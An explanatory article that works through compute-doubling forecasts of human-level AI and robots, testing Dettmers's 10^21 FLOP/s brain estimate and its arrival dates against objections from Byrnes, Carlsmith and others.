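# Compute-doubling arguments that human-level AI and capable robots are far off

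## The argument and how its date is calculated

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do what people can do. A common way to forecast its arrival is to compare computers with the human brain. A forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, looks up how much the best computers do, and calculates how long computers will take to catch up if they keep improving at their recent pace. This method can give an early date, but researchers who estimate that the brain has very high computing power, or who expect chips to improve slowly, get a date many decades away. Some of them conclude that human-level AI cannot come soon, especially in a robot body, which has to see, balance and move in real time.

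These comparisons measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine completes per second, so a machine at 10^15 FLOP/s completes a million billion every second. The figures vary so widely that people usually compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

AI models use computing at two stages. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model, and researchers usually measure it as a total, in FLOP. Running is the computation the model does each time it works. The rate matters here, because a robot has to work out its next step quickly enough to stay upright. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s describes a brain at work, so comparing it with a computer's FLOP/s is a comparison about running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes,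 an AI safety researcher who rejects the argument, describes it as the belief that AGI will never happen, or will never matter much, because running it on chips would take an impossibly large amount of computing and electricity.

### From a gap to a date

The compute gap is the ratio between the computing power that human-level AI would require and the computing power now available. Computers have tended to improve by a constant factor per year, so the forecaster asks how many times the available figure must double before it reaches the required one. The base-2 logarithm gives the answer:

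N = log2(required FLOP/s ÷ available FLOP/s)

A gap of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. The forecaster then multiplies N by the doubling time, the number of years computers take to double in speed, and counts forward:

arrival year = start year + N × doubling time

If compute doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold gap closes in about 20 years. The two-year figure is the usual reading of Moore's Law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Applying it to FLOP/s requires a reason to think that FLOP/s and transistor counts grow at the same rate.

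If the doubling time changes partway, each period's length is its number of doublings times its doubling time, and the total is the sum of those lengths. For example, five doublings at two years each followed by five at three years each take 10 + 15 = 25 years.

If the required figure is the least computing any human-level machine could need, the resulting year is the earliest possible one, and "not before 2050" is a fair conclusion. The argument that human-level AI is far off depends on the figure being this minimum. If the figure is only an amount that would be enough, a more efficient machine might arrive sooner, and the calculation doesn't show how much sooner.

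### Dettmers's calculation of 2015

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers worked through the whole calculation to argue that a technological singularity, the runaway progress that some people expect once AI matches human intelligence, was unlikely in this century. He was responding to the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who by Dettmers's account expected computers to reach the brain's processing power around 2020 and AI to reach human intelligence around 2030. Dettmers used Kurzweil's method with different inputs.

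He used 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, a figure he reached by treating each neuron as a small neural network. He used 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s for computers, which was the speed of the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest, on a benchmark meant to resemble practical work. The brain figure is about 1.85 million times the computer figure. If both are right, Tianhe-2 would have needed about three weeks to reproduce one second of activity in one brain.

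The base-2 logarithm of 1.85 million is 20.8, which Dettmers rounded to 21 doublings. He then gave three dates:

- 2037, "if one uses Moore's Law";
- 2053, at 1.8 years per doubling, which he took to be the average of the previous 60 years;
- 2078, at 3 years per doubling, his allowance for the slower growth of memory and network speeds.

The second and third dates follow from the formula with a start year of 2015, since 21 doublings take 37.8 years at 1.8 years each and 63 years at 3 years each. The first date, 2037, requires a doubling about every 1.05 years, which is faster than Moore's Law as people normally state it. Gordon Moore described a yearly doubling of the number of components on a chip in 1965, but he revised it to every two years in 1975. At two years per doubling, the 21 doublings take 42 years and the date becomes 2057, slightly later than the one Dettmers drew from the historical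 average. Dettmers did not state the doubling time behind 2037, and without a case for yearly doubling the date is hard to defend.

The same fast rate is implicit in Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*. Cannell considers how far hardware could improve after it matches the brain. He reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits on energy efficiency, hardware has about six more to gain, which he converts to perhaps two decades of progress. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, so two decades means one doubling a year. At two years each, they would take four decades.

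Dettmers also made a small error in his start year. He counted from 2015, but his speed for Tianhe-2 is from July 2013, when it was the fastest computer. Counting from 2013 would make the two slower dates two years earlier, 2051 and 2076. The difference hardly matters over such a long period, but the mistake is easy to make, and anyone repeating the calculation can avoid it by taking the start year and the available speed from the same date.

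Dettmers leaned towards a late date. He thought 2078 "might be quite accurate" but added that an estimate beyond 2100 might not be far off, because the benchmark overstates computers' performance on deep learning and his brain figure is a lower bound. At three years per doubling, 2100 is about 28 doublings from 2015, seven more than he counted, so the two corrections together must widen the gap at least 130-fold. He quantified very little of that increase. He wrote that signals travelling backwards through the neuron might almost double the brain's complexity, which would add about one doubling, or three years.

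### How far the date moves when an input changes

A tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power, or in the speed of the available computer, adds or removes 3.3 doublings. That shifts the date by 6 years if each doubling takes 1.8 years, or by 10 years if each takes 3.

In a comment under Dettmers's post, Takayuki Muranushi pointed out that a program could store the results of one step and reuse them in the next, so some of the terms Dettmers had multiplied together should be added instead. That change alone, with the biological numbers left as they were, lowers the brain estimate from 1.075 × 10^21 to about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings, and it makes the date 8 years earlier at the faster of the two rates and 14 years earlier at the slower. Another commenter noted that published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 10^15 to 10^21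 FLOP/s. The table applies the formula across that range and adds a row above it for a brain that needs 100 times Dettmers's lower bound. It starts from 2015, takes 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the available speed, and rounds N to whole doublings.

| Required FLOP/s | Doublings | 1 year each | 1.8 years each | 2 years each | 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
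| 4.4 × 10^19 | 16 | 2031 | 2044 | 2047 | 2063 |
| 1.075 × 10^21 | 21 | 2036 | 2053 | 2057 | 2078 |
| 1.075 × 10^23 | 27 | 2042 | 2064 | 2069 | 2096 |

The argument fails in the top row, because the fastest computer of 2015 was already within one doubling of the brain's estimated computing power. A sceptic about near-term AI who uses this argument therefore has to defend a high estimate of the brain's computing power, and saying that the brain is complicated is not enough.

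The date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the brain estimate, because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while the brain estimate enters only through its logarithm. Lengthening the doubling time from 1.8 years to 3 makes Dettmers's date 25 years later. At 1.8 years per doubling, the brain estimate would have to be about 16,000 times higher to cause the same delay. People argue far more about the neuroscience, but for someone who already accepts a brain estimate near 10^21, a modest disagreement about the pace of hardware can matter more.

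### What the date is a date for

These numbers mean little until the forecaster says what the machine has to do, and authors differ on this more than their shared terms suggest.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that AGI should include robots or other machines that do economically meaningful physical work, because physical work makes up the largest part of the economy. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area who predict AGI within a few years leave physical tasks out of their definition and ignore the resources those tasks would consume. He also argues that factories are already automated and that most of the unsolved problems in robotics, such as stitching sleeves onto a T-shirt, are not worth solving commercially. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the remaining tasks are not economically meaningful, failing at them should not disqualify a machine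 under his definition. He may mean that robots could do such work only at a price nobody would pay, but then his definition depends heavily on cost.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) find it plausible that by 2030 developers will build systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard leaves out physical skills. The omission matters because some things that people find easy, such as walking, have proved much harder for computers than some things that people find hard, such as chess, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. A forecaster could therefore accept DeepMind's 2030 date and still expect to wait a long time for a capable robot. Dettmers would not accept the date, since he also expects the growth in computing behind AI progress to run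 out within a few years.

Other definitions add a limit on cost. The business news site PYMNTS, in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, reported on a survey whose respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could perform all tasks better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. That was 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. The survey also asked when all occupations could be fully automated, and respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two questions should have similar answers, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. According to *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), a study of how researchers understand the word "intelligence", surveys about the arrival of AGI do not focus on how respondents define it. Their dates are therefore an unreliable check on compute calculations.

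The choice of target changes the formula's inputs as well as what the resulting date refers to. In Dettmers's 2015 account, the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that neuroscientists long associated mainly with movement, carries out almost all of the brain's computation. Someone who wants only mental work from AI, and who thinks the cerebellum is mostly there for movement, could remove most of the 10^21. Removing 99% of it would bring the date forward by 12 to 20 years at his two slower rates. Dettmers's answer was that the cerebellum has connections to most regions of the cortex and is crucial to abstract thought.

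A cost limit changes the other side of the ratio. Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which Dettmers priced at about $23 million of electricity a year. Suppose a future machine that draws the same power matches one brain. To undercut a worker paid $50,000 a year, counting electricity alone, it would have to become about 460 times cheaper to run. That takes nearly nine further doublings, this time in FLOP/s per dollar of electricity, so at the same two rates the machine would undercut the worker 16 to 27 years after it matched the brain.

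### Assumptions to check

The argument depends most on the figure for required compute, because that figure has to be a minimum. Dettmers's 10^21 comes from a model of what neurons do. Using it as a minimum also assumes that no machine of any design could get the same abilities from fewer operations.

The calculation also treats a supercomputer as one fast machine, but it consists of thousands of networked processors whose speeds add up only if data reaches each of them in time. Dettmers expected network speed, which he estimated doubles about every three years, to become the bottleneck, so he trusted the 2078 date more than the earlier ones.

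For robots, the argument also assumes that processing the continuous stream of data from a body's eyes, ears and skin in real time takes close to a brain's worth of hardware. The formula has no term for this assumption. Whether it holds depends on how much data the senses deliver and how much of it a robot needs for its task.

The calculation also assumes that chips will keep improving at the same pace for the 38 to 63 years that 21 doublings would take. Dettmers doubted this in 2015, and expected transistors to approach the size of a handful of atoms around 2025. By December 2025 he was claiming that GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, had stopped improving meaningfully in performance per cost around 2018. If he is right, the formula gives no arrival date, because the doubling time grows without limit.

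Dettmers's calculation omits several factors that would change the date. His brain figure covers signals passing through neurons but not learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns well enough to estimate the computation it requires. Including learning would make the date later. Larger budgets would make it earlier, since a buyer can double the available FLOP/s by buying a second machine, provided the two work well together. Better algorithms would also make it earlier, because they get more out of each operation. Allowing time to develop software would make it later, since a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it think. Kurzweil allowed about ten years between the hardware and the first human-level AI, but Dettmers's three dates include no such allowance.

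## Estimating the brain's computing power

Forecasters disagree about the brain's computing power more than about any other input to the calculation. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Almost nobody disputes the number of neurons, but people disagree about how much of a neuron's internal activity a computer would have to reproduce, and about whether the brain's computing power can be used to estimate the least a human-level machine would need.

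### Spikes, synapses and the simplest estimate

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along a single long fibre called the axon. The tips of the axon meet the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, and an electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience. Neuroscientists often summarise it as one number, the synaptic weight.

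An artificial neural network does something similar in outline. Each of its units multiplies incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. This suggests a simple way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, which is to count how many spikes arrive at synapses every second and charge a fixed number of operations for each one:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

In 1999, Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each performing 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark assumed ten times as many synapses but only one spike per second, and got 10^15.

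Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected many estimates of this type for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because of different assumptions about synapse count and firing rate. He warns that their agreement is weak evidence because they share one method, so an error in that method would make them all wrong.

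The firing rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. Carlsmith finds an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second most plausible, which is lower than most earlier authors assumed. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second with that range removes 8 to 11 doublings from the calculation, whatever one assumes about how much computation each spike involves. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, Carlsmith's range gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

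### Dettmers's neuron as a small neural network

Dettmers thinks this method was acceptable a few decades ago but is too crude now, because it leaves out what happens between the synapse and the cell body. His main evidence is the dendritic spike. When enough charge builds up in one branch of a dendrite, it discharges along that branch and opens channels in neighbouring branches, which amplifies the signals there. The discharge may or may not make the whole neuron fire. He says researchers did not have the techniques to show that these events matter for information processing until 2013.

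He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the standard kind of network for recognising images when he wrote. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input, and multiplies and adds at every position. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest result in each neighbourhood. Dettmers matched these parts to biology:

- The chemicals an axon releases, multiplied by the receptors waiting for them, correspond to a matrix of inputs multiplied by a matrix of weights.
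- Charge spreading along a dendrite corresponds to a convolution.
- A dendritic spike, in which one strong signal dominates its neighbours, corresponds to pooling.
- A neuron that reaches its threshold sometimes fails to fire, which resembles dropout, a training trick that switches units off at random.

Charge lingers in a neuron, so its recent inputs matter too. Dettmers used human perception to decide how much of the past to include. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he chose five time steps.

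Steven Byrnes, in a reply he wrote in 2021, laid out the multiplication behind the total:

1.075 × 10^21 = 86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5)

The 86 billion is the number of neurons, and 200 is the number of times per second that the model updates each one. The first bracket covers 10,000 synapses per neuron over five recent time steps. The second covers 50 dendrites per neuron, with five branches each, also over five recent time steps. Because the brackets are multiplied, the model performs one operation for every pairing of a synapse at one of its time steps with a branch at one of its time steps, or 62.5 million operations per neuron per update.

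The estimate mixes two different time steps. Five steps were the right number for video frames a thirtieth of a second long, but a neuron that updates 200 times a second has 5-millisecond steps, so five of them cover only 25 milliseconds. Updating once per frame would cut the total nearly sevenfold, to 1.6 × 10^20. Keeping the fast updates and storing enough of them to cover five frames would take about 33 steps and raise the total more than fortyfold. The treatment of time alone can therefore change the total by more than two orders of magnitude.

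### Why the cerebellum dominates

The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, and Dettmers treated its two main cell types separately. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells, which are tiny. He assumed each has about 15 incoming synapses, and four dendrites with three branches. Purkinje cells are large and number only about 100 million, but each has around 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. He assumed ten branches per dendrite.

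The same calculation as for the total, with five time steps and 200 updates per second, gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the Purkinje cells alone. That is about half of Dettmers's figure for the whole brain, though only about one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell. The granule cells, which are more than half of all neurons, need about 11,000 times less. The Purkinje cells need so much computing power because they have a great many synapses and branches, and the model multiplies the two numbers.

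### What Dettmers left out

Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because he left out many features of the brain, including signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, processing in the tips of the axon, the shape of the dendritic tree, and the small spines on which synapses sit. He also left out electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The largest omission is the chemistry by which incoming signals can set off chains of protein reactions and change which genes a neuron uses. He thinks these mechanisms could add orders of magnitude to the estimate. He excluded some features because they were too complex or too specialised for a blog post, and others because the data to model them did not exist.

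### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepted the number of neurons and let the update rate and synapse count pass. He objected to the two brackets.

For any given branch, most synapses are elsewhere, usually on a different dendrite, so he saw no reason to use a separate operation for every pair of synapse and branch. A summary can carry any influence a synapse has on a distant branch. The model can compute each synapse's effect, combine the effects branch by branch, and pass the combined result to the cell body. The number of operations is then the number of synapses plus the number of branches.

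He made a similar point about time. A simulation can store the neuron's current state, such as the charge in each part, and update it with each new input. That state already includes the effects of past inputs, so the simulation doesn't have to keep five past moments and compare each with every other. Takayuki Muranushi had earlier made a version of the same objection in a comment about reusing stored results, which lowered the total by a factor of 24.

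Byrnes also pointed out that in a typical 5-millisecond step, most synapses have received no input for hundreds of milliseconds. Skipping them cuts the required computation by about another factor of ten, at least on hardware that can skip idle synapses with little overhead.

The table applies his changes one after another. The last column shows the number of doublings from Tianhe-2's 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which Dettmers used as the available speed.

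| Version of the model | Operations per neuron per update | FLOP/s for the brain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers's original | 62.5 million | 1.1 × 10^21 | 20.8 |
| Synapses and branches added | 51,250 | 8.8 × 10^17 | 10.6 |
| Current state in place of stored history | 10,250 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 8.2 |
| Silent synapses skipped | about 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 4.9 |

Byrnes rounded the total reduction to a factor of 50,000. That cuts the 21 doublings to about five and moves the dates from 2053 and 2078 to roughly 2024 and 2030. Replacing one multiplication sign with a plus sign accounts for about ten of the 16 lost doublings.

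The cerebellum dominates Dettmers's estimate because the estimate multiplies synapses by branches. If they add instead, his own cell counts imply that the Purkinje and granule cells together need about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The cerebrum, which has a quarter of the neurons at about 10,000 synapses each, needs about 2.2 × 10^17, or 18 times as much. Leaving out the cerebellum would then lower a forecaster's estimate very little.

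Dettmers had partly conceded the point about time. He wrote that brain simulations which track the flow of charge with differential equations, updating the state step by step, need little computation and are accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution, which needs far more, because engineers know how to train a convolutional network and did not know how to make those simulations learn. That is a reasonable choice for an AI researcher, but it makes the 10^21 partly a figure for one trainable model of a neuron, and a trainable model that needed less computation would lower it.

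Byrnes argued that the omitted chemistry could be very hard to understand and still take little computation to replace. Neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the circuits that neurons use to produce rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code containing a sine function. A detailed physical model of a transistor is also enormously complicated, though hardly any of that detail contributes to the calculation the transistor performs. He also argued that because people can learn rocket engineering, which their ancestors never needed, the brain's way of learning must rely on very general assumptions about the world, and he doubted that such a method could be impossibly intricate. He described this last argument as a clash of intuitions, and it is his weakest, since nobody knows how the brain learns.

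Byrnes told readers not to divide 10^21 by 50,000 and call the result his estimate. He was disputing one number, had no estimate of his own at the time, and deferred to Carlsmith. Shortly before Byrnes replied, Dettmers commented that he still stood by his post. He went further, saying he thought AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. In December 2025, Byrnes added a note that he was more confident in his objections than ever.

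### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, which he calls mechanistic, functional, limit and communication.

The mechanistic method, which he trusts most, is a more careful version of the simple estimate. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for every spike that arrives at a synapse. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of the spike's effect on the next neuron, and the rest of the range allows for complications. He also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for deciding whether to fire. The top of that range is enough for a Hodgkin–Huxley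 model, a set of equations for the currents across the neuron's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. For the whole brain, each of these two allowances comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within that range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He classes most of the mechanisms on Dettmers's list as "other signalling". He does not deny that they matter, but argues that they add little to the total because each is slower than ordinary spikes, less precise in where it acts, rarer, or less clearly connected to performing tasks.

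The functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the work of a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process images. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do its work with 10^9 calculations per second. In 1988 he scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

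Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's summary, describes two weaknesses in Moravec's approach. First, besides finding edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Second, the factor for scaling from the retina to the brain could be anywhere from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares them by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, but he suspects that these networks use far more computing than the task requires.

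He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, so ten pictures a second, roughly a person's pace, take 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale up, he needed to know what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing a network would need to do that work as well as a person. His middle values are 1% and a factor of 100, though he admits that his values for both are "very made-up". The visual cortex holds between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so the result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

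The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result from physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 with low-precision 8-bit numbers. Dettmers's figure is right at that 8-bit ceiling, so a brain that did his arithmetic in the ordinary way would have to be close to the physical limit of efficiency. This doesn't refute him, because the brain need not erase bits the way a chip does. Carlsmith still thinks the computing power needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed the ceiling.

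The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark that measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow per second. Treating synapses as the links, it estimates that the brain follows 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. The computers that AI Impacts examined followed about 1.7 billion links per second for each trillion FLOP/s of computing power. If the same ratio holds for brains, the brain's computing power is equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this figure without having checked it.

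He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He presents these as personal judgements that could be biased, because his training is in philosophy and he thinks the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

The science behind these estimates is also weak. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Since these methods failed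 on a chip that researchers can observe perfectly, it is hard to be confident about which details of a neuron matter.

Carlsmith noticed that experts' answers depended heavily on their starting point. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for a strong reason to complicate it, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that a simplification loses nothing. Dettmers and Byrnes differ in roughly this way, and current neuroscience can't provide either the strong reason or the proof.

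### Byrnes's later guess: one gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run AGI at human speed. The PC would have one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the AGI would have to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes assumed that researchers already knew how to build such a system and had spent about three years making it efficient.

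He started from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and chose low values within it: 10^13 to 10^14 arriving spikes per second and one FLOP for each. He then divided by perhaps another 100, a figure he did not try to justify in detail, because running the neurons' algorithm directly should take less computation than simulating the neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. He gave a similar example from video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly on a PC struggled to do so in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the speed. Emulators with small flaws ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

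After these reductions, Byrnes regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. The main risk he sees to his guess is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computing and make up for it with brute force. He also worries that he has underestimated how much memory the machine would need. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised his estimate of the information an adult brain stores from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100, but he kept his headline probabilities.

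When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that a machine at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration. He thought this was at least 3,000 times too high.

### A misreading of Carlsmith's range

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They describe this as the upper end of Carlsmith's range, which they give as 10^15 to 10^21.

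Carlsmith's report doesn't support that description. His preferred method gives a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 in the middle, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used his best guess, 10^15, as the bottom of their range and his outer limit, 10^21, as the top. They also write that his four methods converge on this range, although the retina estimate alone reaches down to 10^12. Their summary makes 10^20 look like an ordinary value in his report, but it is three orders of magnitude above the top of his preferred range.

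Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimate doesn't depend on the misreading. They add about five orders of magnitude to the low estimates. About three come from the complexity of a neuron. They report that Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with about 1,000 units and hundreds of thousands of weights to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex. The other two come from the firing rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire, and that it could fire about 100 times a second. They compare counting only the spikes to measuring the size of a file by counting only its ones.

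The point about silent neurons is a good one, but Carlsmith's method already covers part of it. He allows up to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, regardless of how often it does. He also lists the possibility of counting computation for each synapse at every time step among the reasons his range might be too low.

The neuron study is better evidence for a high figure, and Carlsmith acknowledged that it could imply about 10^21 for the brain. It measured how large a network researchers needed to reproduce a neuron's output from its input using standard training methods. A smaller network might work equally well, and a machine might match the brain's abilities without reproducing each neuron's output.

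### Copying the whole brain

Estimates are much higher for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough biological detail that the simulation behaves like the original. The computing power required depends on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that represents only the average activity of groups of neurons. Simulating individual neurons and their spikes takes 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the cell's chemistry takes 10^25, and simulating the random motions of single molecules takes 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to think the necessary detail lay between spikes and chemistry, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that a molecular simulation in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Leaving out the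 single-molecule case, the plausible range for emulation is about 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

That range covers 50 doublings, and its top end is useful for predicting when AGI will arrive only if one thinks intelligence depends on individual molecules. Dettmers was sceptical of simulations for a different reason. They can reproduce the brain's patterns of activity without performing any task, such as recognising a picture, that would show they had captured the activity's function.

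The newest work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which estimates how many digital minds the world's computers could support, uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for one human brain. This shows how standard the figure has become but adds no evidence for it.

The next table puts the main estimates into the formula, again with Tianhe-2's 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the available speed.

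| Estimate | FLOP/s | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled up from the retina | 10^14 | already reached |
| Byrnes in 2023, upper limit for AGI | 10^14 | already reached |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 |
| AI Impacts, from communication speed | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 4 to 9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, every neuron's spikes | 10^18 | 11 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 17 to 21 |
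| Dettmers | 1.075 × 10^21 | 21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 34 |
| Markram, every molecule | 4 × 10^29 | 49 |

### Why "enough" does not give a minimum

The case for a distant date depends on the minimum computing power required, which none of these methods measures. Carlsmith compares his project to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If you count 100,000 bricks in the old one, you learn that 100,000 are enough, but not how few you could use.

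Dettmers's phrase "lower bound" obscures this difference. His model leaves out some of what neurons do, so 10^21 may well be a lower bound on the brain's own activity, but a machine could need less.

Dettmers anticipated the objection that intelligence may not need the brain's full complexity, and attributed a version of it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A full account of how a bird flies is extremely complicated, and every detail matters, but an aeroplane flies better on a much simpler principle, the flow of air around a wing. Intelligence could likewise rest on a simpler principle. Dettmers saw some truth in this and agreed that a machine would not have to copy every detail of the brain, but he questioned how far the simplifying could go. If neurons turn out to resemble the networks that engineers already use, he saw little reason to assume that something much simpler would be enough.

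His positive case is that evolution has probably made the brain process information as well as the available calories allow. Brains use a lot of energy, and he argues that selection is strongest on whatever uses the most. By his account, an animal has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can support, and humans could support theirs only after they learned to cook. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, each suited to its job, and distantly related species share circuits that have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. He found it naive to expect engineers to do better when they do not know how the brain learns. He also complained that the promise of better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since only success could settle it.

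This is a serious argument, but it shows less than he needs. Evolution favored brains that used fewer calories, and calories don't convert directly into FLOPs. A process that uses almost no energy in a neuron, such as charge spreading along a dendrite, may take a chip thousands of operations to imitate, while a chip can do exact arithmetic far faster than any neuron. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. Carlsmith lists limits on the brain's volume and energy, the need to grow it from a small genome, and the inability to redesign it from scratch. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum may be a workaround for slow signals between neurons, a problem that chips mostly don't have.

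The computing needed also depends on the task. People did not evolve to play chess, which turned out to need very little computing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said that a program can play much better than any human with far less computing power than an insect's brain has. Byrnes found this plausible after a rough check in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which compared a chess network of under 50 million weights with a honey bee's roughly one billion synapses. Science and engineering probably use the brain better than chess does, but Christiano did not claim to know by how much.

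Christiano also gave the best reason to treat the brain's computing power as a minimum. He told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. A machine that matched people at everything would have to match them at those tasks too, which would take nearly as much computing as the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Moving, seeing and handling objects are likely examples, since animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, so the evolutionary argument is stronger for a robot than for a program that writes code.

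Byrnes takes a position between two views of how efficient AGI will be compared with the brain. Some people expect AGI to be dramatically more efficient because evolution barely selected for the abilities they care about. Others expect machines to stay far less efficient for a long time because evolution put so much fine-tuned machinery into the brain. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, but when someone proposes a better design for intelligence, he often finds that the brain already uses it. Apart from the advantages of a different material, he expects AGI to gain perhaps a factor of two in efficiency by dropping functions such as smell.

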